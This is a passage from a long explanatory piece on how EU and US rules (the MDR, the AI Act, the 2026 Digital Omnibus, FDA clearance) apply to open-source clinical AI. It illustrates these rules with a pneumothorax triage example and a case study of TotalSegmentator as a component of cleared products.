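Open-source projects often consist of a general platform with add-ons, and the guidance lets a manufacturer treat the platform and add-ons separately. An image viewer that only stores and displays scans can remain outside the MDR while its pneumothorax add-on is a medical device. The spin-off would have to show that radiologists can use the add-on safely through the viewer's interface, even if others maintain the viewer.

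### Classification under Rule 11

The MDR has four risk classes, from class I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to class III (high risk). Rule 11 puts software in class IIa if it provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". The class rises to IIb if such a decision may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it may cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that only monitors the body is in class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

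Little software falls into class I, because MDCG applies the first sentence of the rule to medical software in general. Its few class I examples include an app that estimates a user's fertile days to support conception.

Read literally, the rule could put almost any diagnostic program in class III, since a wrong diagnosis of many conditions may kill someone. MDCG narrows it to harms that are reasonably likely if the software's information is wrong. It also provides a table, adapted from IMDRF's risk categories, as an indication of the class:

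| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

A large pneumothorax can compress the heart and kill quickly, so the spin-off's program belongs in the first row. A radiologist still reads every image and makes the diagnosis, but the program determines who waits, and IMDRF counts triage as driving clinical management rather than only informing it. The program therefore falls into class IIb.

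If the spin-off instead offered the same model to emergency doctors as the diagnostic basis for inserting a chest drain, the model would move to class III. MDCG guidance assigns image analysis for acute stroke treatment decisions to class III for the same reason. But it assigns software that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor to class IIa because, although cancer is a critical condition, the ranking only informs the doctor's choice.

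The table isn't binding. An assessor could still argue that the triage program belongs in class III, because a patient whose pneumothorax it misses may die at the back of the queue. If the manufacturer disagreed, the authority in the manufacturer's home country would decide.

### From class to CE mark

#### Safety and performance

Every device must meet the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the MDR. For software, these include repeatable and reliable results, development according to the state of the art, risk management, information security and testing. The manufacturer must also state the minimum hardware, network and security measures the program needs.

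The spin-off has to identify how its program could fail. Somebody might give it a child's X-ray, for instance, and get a score that looks normal. The developers would record this hazard, add a check that rejects images of children, test the check, and document the remaining risk. They would have to do similar work for the open-source libraries the program uses.

#### Clinical evaluation

The manufacturer must support its medical claims with clinical evidence. For software, MDCG guidance from 2020 divides this work into three parts. The first is to show that the output corresponds to the medical condition, which is easy here because doctors already diagnose pneumothorax from X-rays. The second is to show that the program processes its input correctly and reliably, for instance on images from different machines. The third is to show that the results are clinically useful in the intended patients.

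A good score on a public dataset may be misleading evidence for the third part. If many of the training images show patients who already have a chest drain, the model may have learned to recognize the drain. It could then miss untreated patients, the people the flag is meant to find. The spin-off would need results from untreated adults, preferably at hospitals that had supplied no training data. A class III device would generally also need a clinical investigation, a formal study on patients.

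#### The notified body and the CE mark

A manufacturer of class I software can usually declare conformity itself. For the other classes it needs a *notified body*, an independent organization that an EU state has designated to assess devices. The notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can then issue a certificate that lasts up to five years, during which it audits the manufacturer at least once a year.

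Only 51 of these organizations exist under the MDR, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise that regulation. The Commission concedes that manufacturers cannot predict how long certification will take and that practice differs across the EU.

Once it has the certificate, the spin-off signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. In the declaration, the spin-off, as manufacturer, states that its product complies, and the certificate supports that statement. The European Union has no central agency like the FDA to clear devices.

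#### Registration and monitoring

The manufacturer must give the device a unique identifier and register it in EUDAMED, the EU's device database, where registration became mandatory in May 2026. A manufacturer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

After release, the manufacturer must collect data on how the device performs and, for class IIb, update a safety report every year. It has 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and two for a serious threat to public health. It must also assess every change to the software. If a new version measured the size of the pneumothorax to help doctors decide whether to insert a drain, the spin-off would have to reconsider the device's class, and the notified body would have to review the change before release.

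### Free supply and commercial activity

A manufacturer must complete these steps before it places the device on the market. The MDR defines *placing on the market* as the first "making available" of a device in the EU. Making available means supplying the device "in the course of a commercial activity, whether in return for payment or free ...".

A developer can't avoid the MDR just by charging nothing. If a company gave away the pneumothorax program to attract customers for paid support, the supply would be commercial. But supplying a device for free outside any commercial activity does not count as placing it on the market.

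It can be hard to tell which side of this line a university is on. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, links commercial activity to a business-related context, in which a nonprofit can also operate. It calls for judging each case by how regular the supply is, what the product is and what the supplier intends. Whether publishing source code meets the test remains disputed. Article 5(5) has separate rules for devices that a hospital makes and uses itself.

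The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) applies to software only if it has a medical purpose. It doesn't apply to uploading a model meant purely for research, even if a business publishes it.

### When someone else becomes responsible

Open-source licenses invite people to change software and pass it on. Under Article 16 of the MDR, a person who does this with a device already on the market can take on the manufacturer's duties. There are three ways in which this happens:

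- supplying the device under one's own name or trademark, unless an importer or distributor has agreed with the manufacturer that the manufacturer remains responsible and appears on the label
- changing the device's intended purpose
- modifying the device in a way that may affect its compliance

Suppose the spin-off obtains its CE mark for the pneumothorax program and keeps the code public. A reseller that offers the program for children has changed the program's purpose, because the original covers only adults. An IT contractor that supplies the program with weights retrained on a client's X-rays has modified it in a way that may affect compliance. The reseller and the contractor would each need their own evidence and, at this risk class, their own notified body certificate. The article exempts someone who adapts a device for an individual patient without changing its purpose. An importer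 or distributor may also translate the instructions, subject to conditions.

Article 16 applies only to something that is already a device. If a company takes a research-only model from a repository and sells it for diagnosis, the company is the manufacturer from the first sale, because there is no earlier manufacturer whose duties it could take over.

### What the AI Act exempts

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI across all sectors of the economy. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses, with three exceptions. The Act still applies to systems "placed on the market or put into service as high-risk AI systems", to practices that Article 5 prohibits, and to systems with transparency duties under Article 50, such as chatbots, whose users must be told they are talking to a machine.

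The first exception removes most clinical AI from the exemption. The AI Act's high-risk rules exist to protect people's health, safety and rights, and publishing the code does not reduce the harm to a patient whose collapsed lung goes unnoticed. The exemption also changes little for the systems it does cover, because the Act places few duties on systems outside these three groups.

Some medical models that people call open-source wouldn't qualify anyway, because their licenses forbid commercial use. The Act's preamble describes a free and open-source license as one that lets users run, copy, change and redistribute the software. It also excludes components that the developer charges for or otherwise monetizes.

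Open-source developers can benefit from several narrower provisions:

- **Research.** The Act does not apply to AI that somebody develops and uses solely for scientific research. For a research-only imaging model, this is often more useful than the open-source exemption.
- **General-purpose models.** Developers of open models that can perform many different tasks may skip some of the Act's documentation duties if they publish the weights and information on the architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers on a large scale, don't get this relief.
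- **Components.** A company that builds a high-risk system must sign agreements with its suppliers on the information and help it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components don't have to sign, but the developer of a general-purpose model does.

None of these provisions exempts the company that puts the finished medical product on the market. If the spin-off built its program from exempt components, it would still have to prove that the whole system complied.

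### When medical software is high-risk

Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes a medical AI system high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device must be assessed by an independent "notified body". The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that most AI devices meet both conditions, because Rule 11 puts them in a class that requires this assessment. The triage program is in class IIb, so it is high-risk. A class I program that its manufacturer can certify alone is not high-risk under Article 6(1), but the Act separately lists systems for the triage of emergency patients as high-risk.

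The Act permits systems it classifies as high-risk if they meet its requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation, automatic logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Many of these resemble the MDR's requirements, but the data rules are more specific. The spin-off would have to examine whether its training images represent the patients on whom hospitals will use the program, and look for biases that could harm some of them. If it had trained the program on a public dataset from two American hospitals, it might lack the information to do this.

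The Act also places duties on the *deployer*, here the hospital that uses the system. The hospital must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. The MDR deals mainly with manufacturers and covers much less of what a hospital must do with software after buying it.

Responsibility can shift under the AI Act much as it does under Article 16 of the MDR. A company that turns a general open-weight model into a diagnostic assistant becomes the *provider*, the Act's counterpart to the manufacturer. The original developer must then provide documentation, known limitations and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A well-written research-use notice might therefore protect a developer from this duty too, although the law gives no sample wording.

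### The 2026 Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply to medical devices until August 2, 2028. The original date was August 2, 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 8, 2026, postponed it by one year. The law entered into force on July 27. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text from the EU's Official Journal, including the new date for high-risk systems under Article 6(1). A notice from the industry association MedTech Europe (2026) gives the original date as August 2026, which would make the delay two years.

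Medical devices remain in Section A of Annex I, which lists the laws whose products must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Almost none of the Act applies to products under the laws in Section B, and lawmakers are to build AI requirements into those laws instead. The European Parliament wanted to move medical devices to Section B, but the Council, which represents the member states, opposed this and prevailed, so the published text moves only machinery.

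To reduce overlap, the Commission must adopt rules by August 2, 2027, that specify where the AI Act's requirements may give way because a product law already provides equal or better protection. The rules must not lower the overall level of protection. They can cover most of the provider's duties but not the hospital's, which are in Article 26 and will probably remain.

A system already on the market before August 2028 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change, and it isn't obvious which public hospitals this includes. The exemption for existing systems gives manufacturers a reason to certify early and then change little, which could discourage them from retraining a model whose accuracy has declined.

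### One set of rules or two

MedTech Europe, the device makers' association, argues in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that the device rules are already rigorous enough and that a second layer of rules adds complexity and cost without making products safer. It warns that patients may wait longer for new technology. It wants the AI Act's high-risk requirements to apply to devices only through the MDR and its sister regulation on laboratory tests, with no duplicate assessment.

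The first argument for keeping both laws is consistency. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union (2026) explain that the AI Act provides common protection across sectors, for fundamental rights as well as health and safety. They allow a product law to replace one of the AI Act's requirements only where it protects people equally well. A notified body that checks how accurately a program detects pneumothorax overall might not check whether the program misses more cases in one ethnic group, an issue that the AI Act's data rules address directly.

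The Omnibus keeps the AI requirements within the ordinary MDR assessment, so one notified body can examine both the AI and MDR requirements, and manufacturers do not necessarily need two certificates. MDCG (2025) strongly encourages manufacturers to add the AI Act's paperwork to the documents they already keep for the MDR. The Omnibus also provides for a simplified technical documentation form for smaller companies.

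Industry's complaint is most convincing where the AI Act and the MDR impose nearly identical duties, as with risk management and quality systems, and where the means to comply are missing. Legislators acknowledge that technical standards for the AI Act are late. Notified bodies for devices have until January 28, 2028, to apply for designation under the Act, only six months before the rules take effect. These problems are reasons to remove specific duplicates and prepare notified bodies in time, but they are weaker reasons to drop the rules on training data or the duties of hospitals, for which the MDR has no close equivalent.

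### The proposed revision of the MDR

The dispute has moved to the Commission's proposal of December 16, 2025, to simplify the MDR. The proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI and move devices to Section B of the AI Act's list, the change that Parliament failed to secure in the Omnibus. The Commission could then add AI requirements to device law through secondary legislation. Until it did, manufacturers would have to meet only the MDR's general requirements, and hospitals would no longer have the AI Act's deployer duties unless device law replaced them.

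The proposal would also change how the MDR classifies software. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* that experts at an industry conference said it would make the classes clearer. The Commission intends some software to fall into a lower class. A program that dropped from IIa to I would generally no longer need a notified body, so it would stop being high-risk under Article 6(1), even if devices stayed in Section A. For a small open-source project, the change of class could matter more than the debate over the two laws, though its software would reach patients with no outside assessment.

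Member states are divided on the details. According to the Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), several support limiting how the AI Act applies to devices, while some want broader powers to set AI requirements than those proposed. Several are also wary of the combined effect of so many simplifications. The Council had not agreed on a position by then.

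Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council's report gave early 2027 as the expected date of Parliament's vote, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) gives December 2026. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a final text. If that text does not take effect by August 2, 2028, the spin-off will have to comply with both laws, except where the Commission has already removed an overlap.

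## Why most open-source clinical AI is never authorized

A spin-off that sells a pneumothorax program has a reason to pay for certification, because it can't supply EU hospitals without it. The university group that trained the model usually has no such reason. It can publish the code and weights in an afternoon, but the model stays unauthorized unless somebody decides to turn it into a product, pays for the work and remains responsible for the product.

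Nobody appears to have counted how many open-source clinical models hold an authorization. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* list doesn't record code licenses. Counting would be hard even if it did, because regulators authorize finished products rather than models. A company might build one cleared program from three public models, or retrain a public model so heavily that people would disagree about whether it was still the same model. A few open-source projects, such as Tidepool Loop, have obtained authorization, while many others tell users that their software is only for research.

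### No one to act as manufacturer

Suppose 40 people in eight countries have contributed to an X-ray model. None of them can promise a regulator how the others will respond to a report of an injury, and a notified body would have no organization to audit. To apply for authorization, they would have to found an organization or persuade an existing one to adopt the software, as the nonprofit Tidepool adopted Loop.

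That organization needs more than programmers. According to the Johner Institute, it must have skills that include quality and risk management, usability engineering and regulatory affairs, along with named people in the roles the law requires. A university could take this on, but it would be responsible for a product that one of its departments wrote, possibly long after the department had lost interest. The institute believes many universities underestimate the effort.

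### Fees and staff

The fees in FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* for October 2026 through September 2027 are as follows:

| Fee | Standard | Small business |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo request | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| Annual registration | $13,785 | $13,785 |

A small company that submits one 510(k) application would pay $20,948 in its first year, including registration. The FDA can waive later registration fees for small businesses in financial hardship, but not the first one. Only businesses that the agency has qualified as small get the reduced application fees, so a large university hospital may have to pay the standard fees.

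In Europe, notified bodies set their own fees. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of the EU's device regulations puts the average fee for a manufacturer's first quality system certificate at €43,417, with another €23,469 a year for upkeep. Devices that need a separate product certificate cost an average of €75,532 more, plus €16,571 a year.

Manufacturers spend far more on staff than on fees. In a Commission survey, 25 manufacturers reported that a first quality system certificate cost an average of €641,878, including documentation, clinical data and employees' time. They made all kinds of devices, and large companies reported much higher costs than small ones, so a small software group might spend considerably less. The proportions are probably a better guide than the totals. The notified body's fee is about 7% of the full cost, although the fee and the full cost come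 from different surveys. Medical Device Network reports that a MedTech Europe survey also attributed 7% of compliance costs to these fees, and 90% to personnel.

A company can hope to recover this money from sales, but Harish and colleagues explain that an open-source developer usually can't. Patents protect models weakly, and a developer who publishes the code can't keep it secret. Without either protection, the developer can't charge prices high enough to pay for validation. Developers therefore do cheaper work, such as testing a model on records they already have, and are less likely to run a prospective trial. In the United States, the developer who pays for the first clearance also helps its competitors, who can take the same code and cite the first product as the predicate when they apply for their own clearance.

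### Duties that outlast the project

A research grant often lasts three years and a doctorate not much longer, but a manufacturer must monitor its product for at least as long as it is on the market. If a doctoral student finishes a model in the second year of a three-year grant and the university applies for authorization in the third, a review as long as the FDA's 767-day review of Tidepool Loop would end after the grant did. The student might be working elsewhere by the time hospitals began to send in complaints. At the Commission's average, five years of upkeep on a quality system certificate would also cost the university about €117,000 in fees alone, with no revenue from the software to cover them.

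Changes to the code also have to go through the quality system. The maintainer of a public repository may accept a stranger's improvement and release it the next day, but the manufacturer of an authorized device has to test each change first and may have to wait for a review. Kiwa's *Keeping our partnership strong and affordable*, which gives one notified body's prices for 2026, lists a fee of €830 for reviewing a notified change. The testing and paperwork required before the manufacturer submits the change are a larger burden than this fee. A manufacturer that uses GitHub for version control must also validate it for that purpose.

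Companies have ways to change software after it is authorized. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* counts 12 authorizations that quarter that referred to a predetermined change control plan, and describes several firms that returned to the FDA with altered products, including Lunit with a changed mammography model. An open-source group could also freeze one version for authorization and keep developing another in public. It would then have to maintain both and make sure hospitals didn't install the newer one by mistake.

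### What academic careers reward

Academic researchers need publications to get jobs and promotions. A risk management file earns them little credit, even if it takes longer to write than the paper. Publishing code may help their careers. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026) found that healthcare AI papers that shared code and used public data received 110% more citations on average than papers that did neither. This is only a correlation, and well-funded groups may be both more open and more widely cited. But researchers get any benefit from publishing code whether or not the software is ever authorized.

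Wu and colleagues estimated how much of this research others could reproduce by running the same code on the same data. They collected 528 papers from three specialist conferences and 2,082 from the medical database PubMed, published from 2018 to 2024 (a diagram in the paper gives 635 and 2,404). A program searched each text for links to code and the names of well-known public datasets. By this measure, 74% of the papers used private data or did not share code. Fewer than 20% of the PubMed papers linked to code. Conference papers did so more often, and the proportion that did rose over time.

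The automated search counted a link as shared code whether or not the code worked, and it missed less familiar datasets. When the researchers read 30 of the papers themselves, they found code in 23%, the same as the program did, but public data in 50%, where the program had found 33%. The 74% is therefore probably too high, though a careful count would still leave many papers that outsiders can't reproduce.

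Published code lets others find certain errors, such as *data leakage*, in which information from the test cases gets into the training and makes a model look better than it is. For example, if images of the same patient are in both the training and test sets, the model may recognize the patient instead of the disease. Wu and colleagues cite leakage in models for detecting COVID-19 and predicting premature birth. A reader with the code can see how the developers divided the patients, but can't rerun the test without the data. Even the code and data together wouldn't show how the model performs at another hospital. A company applying for authorization would have to produce that evidence itself.

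### Software licenses that block adoption

If the developers won't act as manufacturer, a company could adopt the model, but the software license may prevent this. The survey by Alkaeed and colleagues, in which none of 45 models clearly met all three criteria of the Open Source AI Definition, gives an idea of how often. They searched publications, the repositories Hugging Face and GitHub, and the model indexes of major developers, from 2019 to September 2026. They included a model if:

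- its developers presented it as a foundation model or large language model
- it was for health or biomedicine, or was a general model on which such models build
- it had a paper, a preprint or a versioned model card that others could cite.

These rules exclude most small networks built for one task, such as finding fractures on X-rays, even though many authorized products do this kind of work. So the survey describes the newer and larger models, not open-source clinical AI in general.

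| License on the weights | Models |
|---|---|
| Approved by the Open Source Initiative | 16 |
| The developer's own terms | 8 |
| Community license with restrictions on use | 6 |
| Non-commercial | 4 |
| Non-commercial, no adapted versions | 4 |
| None declared | 6 |
| Weights not released | 1 |

Eight of the models bar commercial use. The terms of one of them, the pathology model CONCH, also forbid commercial use of any model trained on its outputs, so a company can't avoid the restriction by using them to train a substitute. Companies have no clear permission to build products with the six models that have no license. Terms can also tighten between versions. The company Paige released its pathology model Virchow under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, but licensed its successor, Virchow2, only for non-commercial use.

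The models failed to meet the definition for different reasons. Alkaeed and colleagues write that those with approved licenses do not release their training code, but their table lists two of them, BioBART and Merlin, as releasing it. HuatuoGPT-II came closest because its developers published the weights, code and training data, but it builds on other models with separate terms.

A restrictive license is easier to overcome than the other obstacles because the owner can grant a company different terms. But a company still has to want the product enough to ask for them, and a model with dozens of contributors or several parent models may have more than one owner.

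### The research-use notice as a legal strategy

A research-use notice lets developers lawfully avoid these requirements, because software intended only for research is not a medical device. The Johner Institute advises developers to state explicitly that their software is not a medical device and is not for diagnosing or treating disease. It also lists teaching and developing medical devices as purposes that keep software outside the rules. A company can therefore build the software into its own product. TotalSegmentator, a free program that outlines organs on scans, has such a notice and is also a component of cleared products.

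A one-sentence notice in a repository costs a developer nothing and doesn't reduce citations or the number of research users. Authorization costs hundreds of thousands of euros, by the Commission's averages, and mainly adds the right to offer the software for patient care, which many research groups never planned to do. Most of these groups would probably still choose the notice even if regulators charged no fees.

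A radiologist who wants to use a model with a research-only notice on patients has to find a company that will take responsibility for it, persuade the hospital to do so, or ignore the notice. A hospital that takes responsibility faces the same burdens as one that builds its own software.

### What the small number of authorizations means

#### Research code should not treat patients

On one view, the scarcity of authorized open-source models shows that the rules work. Most research models have been tested only a few times on stored data, often at the hospital that supplied the training data, and nobody has committed to monitoring them afterward. Clinical testing also seems to matter for products on the market. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites research in which AI devices that regulators approved without clinical validation were 2.8 times more likely to be recalled. If commercial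 products fail more often without such testing, it is reasonable to keep untested research code away from patients.

Authorization doesn't reliably separate tested software from untested software. The same article reports that 24% of 903 FDA-authorized AI devices had no clinical performance study. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found reports of randomized trials for only six. Studies of patient outcomes are rarer still, as Lunde found in the *PLOS Digital Health* review. A well-tested open model could therefore have better evidence than a cleared competitor and still not be permitted in clinical use. This is a good argument for requiring more evidence for authorized products, but a weaker one for admitting research code, which would add more untested software with, in most cases, no one responsible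 for investigating failures.

#### The rules are too heavy for nonprofits

Others blame the rules themselves. *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers* (Svempe, 2026) surveyed makers of medical software registered in the EU's device database. Of the 35 that replied, 31 said the added costs of the MDR had a significant or severe impact on their business. Eight had withdrawn a product, six had canceled a launch and 10 were at least considering closing down. The rules would presumably be even harder on a nonprofit with no customers.

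The survey is weak evidence of how common these problems are. Svempe wrote to 691 addresses and about 5% answered. Companies with such problems had more reason to reply. The respondents were also manufacturers that had already registered a product, so the survey can't show how many research groups considered applying and gave up.

The Commission has proposed that notified bodies cut their fees by half for micro-enterprises and by a quarter for small ones. Team-NB's *Micro and Small Enterprise Considerations* (2026), a position paper from the notified bodies' association, opposes this. It argues that small manufacturers usually need more assessment than large ones, because their files raise more questions, contain more faults and need more rounds of correction. Team-NB's members would lose income from the cuts, but the Commission's own averages suggest that the cuts would achieve little, since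 halving the fee for a first quality system certificate would save about €22,000 of a full cost of some €640,000. Being small or giving its software away also does not make an inexperienced manufacturer safer for patients.

In the United States, an applicant evidently doesn't need a long list of AI products to get one authorized. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* reports that 228 of the 372 companies and other applicants behind 952 AI devices had only one on the market. Some of these may be large firms with a single AI product, and the figure doesn't show how many are nonprofits.

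Several proposals would reduce the cost without lowering the standard. Team-NB suggests public grants for testing and clinical studies, and early, non-binding advice on whether a planned study would be adequate, so that a small group doesn't pay for an inadequate one. It also concedes that yearly re-examination of a single, unchanged product often adds little. Harish and colleagues propose shared, regularly updated test datasets that any developer could use to check whether a model works outside the hospital where it was developed. These measures would help an open-source project more than a discount on fees, but the project would still need a manufacturer.

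Supporters of open source also argue that public code needs less official scrutiny because more people inspect it. There seems to be no study that compares how often people check open and closed clinical models, so openness can't yet replace a regulator's review. Harish and colleagues argue that anyone can test an open model on new patients, whereas only customers can run a proprietary one, and that outsiders have often found faults in proprietary software well after hospitals adopted it. But they don't measure how often people actually test open models. Wu and colleagues point to studies in which researchers reused older data-preparation code that may never have been rigorously audited. Copies and downloads don't prove inspection either, since people can copy a repository without reading it.

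#### Users ignore the notices

The last view is that research-use notices are a formality, and that the low number of authorizations leaves out a good deal of clinical use. Nothing technical stops a doctor from running a research-only model on a patient's scan, and the developers would probably never know.

Some users may never see a warning. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the documents that describe a model to its users, on Hugging Face and found that only about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which fewer than half of the models on the platform had a card. Both results are for AI models in general, and developers of medical models may be more careful.

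Nobody seems to have measured how often doctors use these models in care, and missing or unread warnings don't show that they do. The best-documented case of unauthorized software in routine use, Epic's sepsis model, was proprietary, and hospitals got it from their records supplier rather than a public repository. The warnings also affect people who do read them. A hospital's lawyers may refuse to approve a model because of one, and a company that wants to sell the model for diagnosis knows that it will have to obtain authorization itself.

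## TotalSegmentator: a research tool that is also a component of cleared products

TotalSegmentator is a free program that outlines organs, bones, muscles and blood vessels on CT and MRI scans. Radiology researchers in Switzerland developed it. Their project page, University Hospital Basel's *TotalSegmentator*, states that it is "not a medical device and is not intended for clinical usage", but the current page also says that the program is part of several FDA-authorized products. Both statements can be true because the FDA authorizes a finished product for a stated use, and a company can take responsibility for a product that contains someone else's research code.

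### How the program works

*Segmentation* means deciding which parts of a scan belong to which structure. A CT scan is a three-dimensional grid of tiny blocks called voxels, and TotalSegmentator labels each one as liver, left kidney, background and so on. Multiplying the number of liver voxels by the volume of one voxel gives the volume of the liver. Radiologists can outline structures by hand, but this is slow, and two radiologists may draw different outlines.

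To train the CT version, Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues (*TotalSegmentator*, 2022) took a random sample of 1,368 scans from the hospital's archive and excluded 164, for instance because sections were missing. They needed outlines of 104 structures on the remaining 1,204 scans, too many to draw from scratch, so they outlined the first five patients, trained a preliminary network on them, and corrected the network's outlines for the next patients. They retrained it as the number of corrected scans grew, until a person had reviewed the outlines on every scan. They then trained a new network on 1,082 of the scans, used 57 for validation and kept 65 for testing.

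They measured accuracy with the *Dice score*, which is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. A score of 1 means the outlines match perfectly, and 0 means they don't overlap. The network averaged 0.943 on the test scans. A faster version, which works at 3 mm resolution instead of 1.5 mm, averaged 0.840, mostly because its edges were less precise.

The score of 0.943 may be somewhat too high. The reference outlines began as the output of earlier networks of the same type, so they may have been easier for the final network to match than independently drawn outlines. Wasserthal and colleagues argue that fully manual outlines in the test set would have caused more bias, because they would have differed systematically from the training outlines. On scans from an American hospital, the network scored 0.849 for 13 structures, compared with 0.932 for the same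 structures on the Basel test scans. Some of this drop may come from different conventions about where an organ ends. The network's typical errors included missing small parts of the colon and confusing neighboring vertebrae or ribs.

MRI is harder because the same organ can look bright or dark depending on the scanner's settings. *TotalSegmentator MRI* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Berger and colleagues, 2025) describes an MRI version that covers 80 structures. The study used 616 MRI and 527 CT examinations. The average score was 0.839 on 55 test scans from the study's own collection. On two outside collections of 20 scans each, it was 0.886 and 0.890 for 40 of the structures. The researchers excluded children and scans with major distortions, such as those caused by metal, so these scores don't show how well the program works for children or patients with metal implants.

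More than 300,000 people use the CT version to process over 100,000 images a day, according to the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 press release *Researchers Develop AI Model to Automatically Segment MRI Images*.

### A cleared product that contains it

*Comp2Comp* (Rao, Jensen et al., 2026) describes Abdominal Aortic Quantification (AAQ), a product that includes TotalSegmentator. AAQ measures the widest part of the abdominal aorta on CT scans that doctors may have ordered for other reasons. Its purpose is to find aneurysms, which are bulges in the artery that can burst. The FDA cleared AAQ in July 2025, and Bunkerhill Health is the company responsible for it.

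TotalSegmentator plays a small but necessary part in AAQ. Its spine model finds the lumbar vertebrae, L1 to L5, and AAQ crops the scan to that region so that it doesn't measure the part of the aorta in the chest. A separate network then outlines the aorta. Of the 1,804 scans used to train that network, 1,204 came from the Basel researchers' public dataset.

Other products are harder to identify, because manufacturers don't have to name every open-source component in the public summary of an FDA application. Radformation's (2024) summary for AutoContour, a radiation therapy planning program, lists 1,082 training scans and 65 test scans for 11 structures, including the heart's chambers. Wasserthal and colleagues used the same numbers of scans, and some of Radformation's training scans came from Switzerland. Radformation therefore probably trained its models for these structures on the Basel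 dataset, although it doesn't name the dataset in its summary. That would not make TotalSegmentator itself a component of AutoContour, because a company can train its own network on public scans without using the published one.

### How a manufacturer takes in outside code

The international standard for medical device software, IEC 62304, calls components like this *software of unknown provenance*, or SOUP. The term covers any generally available software that wasn't developed for use in a medical device, even if its developers are known. TotalSegmentator qualifies because it was developed for research. The FDA's guidance uses the term *off-the-shelf software* for generally available components whose development the manufacturer doesn't fully control. This includes operating systems, so nearly every medical program depends on some off-the-shelf software.

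Neither the standard nor the guidance requires the original developers to have followed medical device rules. Instead, the manufacturer has to show what the component is, what it needs to do, how it could fail and how the company will keep track of it. For a product like AAQ, the manufacturer would do roughly the following.

TotalSegmentator keeps changing, so the company chooses one version, records exactly which one it is and uses only that version in its product. The 2022 results are for version 1, while NIH's *TotalSegmentator on Biowulf*, a guide for users of a US government research computer, shows version 2.18.0. The program normally downloads its weights automatically, so the company would need to package the tested weights with its product. It would also have to check the software license for each function. The main CT and MRI models are free for any use, but some others, such as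 the detailed heart model, require a paid license for commercial use.

In the risk analysis, the company looks for known faults and works out how each could harm a patient. For AAQ, an important fault is the spine model's tendency to confuse neighboring vertebrae. If the model mistook the lowest chest vertebra for L1, AAQ could crop the scan too high and measure the wrong part of the aorta. If the labels shifted the other way, AAQ might crop out part of an aneurysm. AAQ rejects a scan when it can't find L1 to L5, but this check wouldn't catch a scan with all five labels off by one. AAQ also produces a video of its outline and identifies the slice with the widest diameter, so a radiologist could see where it measured.

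The company tests the whole product on the one task it will advertise. Rao and colleagues compared AAQ's measurements with those of three radiologists on 258 scans from four institutions that had supplied no training data. The average error was about 1.6 mm, below the preset limit of 2 mm. Any cropping mistakes would have contributed to that error, so the test covered TotalSegmentator's part in the product as well as the newer network.

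The same study shows how testing can narrow a product's stated use. The average error was about 4 mm on 39 scans of patients with an endograft, a tube that surgeons place inside a weakened aorta. The FDA application excluded these patients, and the clearance covers only adults who have not had surgery on the abdominal aorta.

Like any company that uses an outside library, Bunkerhill has to look for reports of new faults itself. It also has to test a new spine model in AAQ before using it, even if that model is more accurate on its own.

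In the European Union, such products typically belong in class IIa, according to *TotalSegmentator*, a blog post by the Italian software company noze. Rule 11 could put a product for planning operations in class IIb.

AAQ's own code is also public, as part of Comp2Comp, an open-source collection of programs from Stanford that does not itself have FDA clearance. Bunkerhill took the AAQ module through its quality management system "without changes", and the FDA cleared the result. Rao and colleagues invite readers to download the public version and write that it could be used in clinical care. A hospital that used the public version this way could learn a lot from the published tests if it had the same version, but it would not have the cleared product, and no company would be obliged to investigate a wrong measurement.

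### How the free version reaches hospitals

Radiologists don't need to write code to use TotalSegmentator. *New extension*, a thread on the 3D Slicer forum, announced an add-on that segments a whole-body CT scan in two minutes. Slicer's license advises against clinical use, but the extension runs as easily on a patient's scan as on a research scan.

The company behind the image viewer OsiriX also offers a plugin, which OsiriX's *TotalSegmentator* promotes as "revolutionizing the workflow for radiologists". A notice further down the page restricts the plugin to reviewing, research and teaching, and rules out primary diagnosis, clinical workflow and patient care. Despite the notice, a radiologist could easily take the promotional line as an invitation to use the plugin at work.

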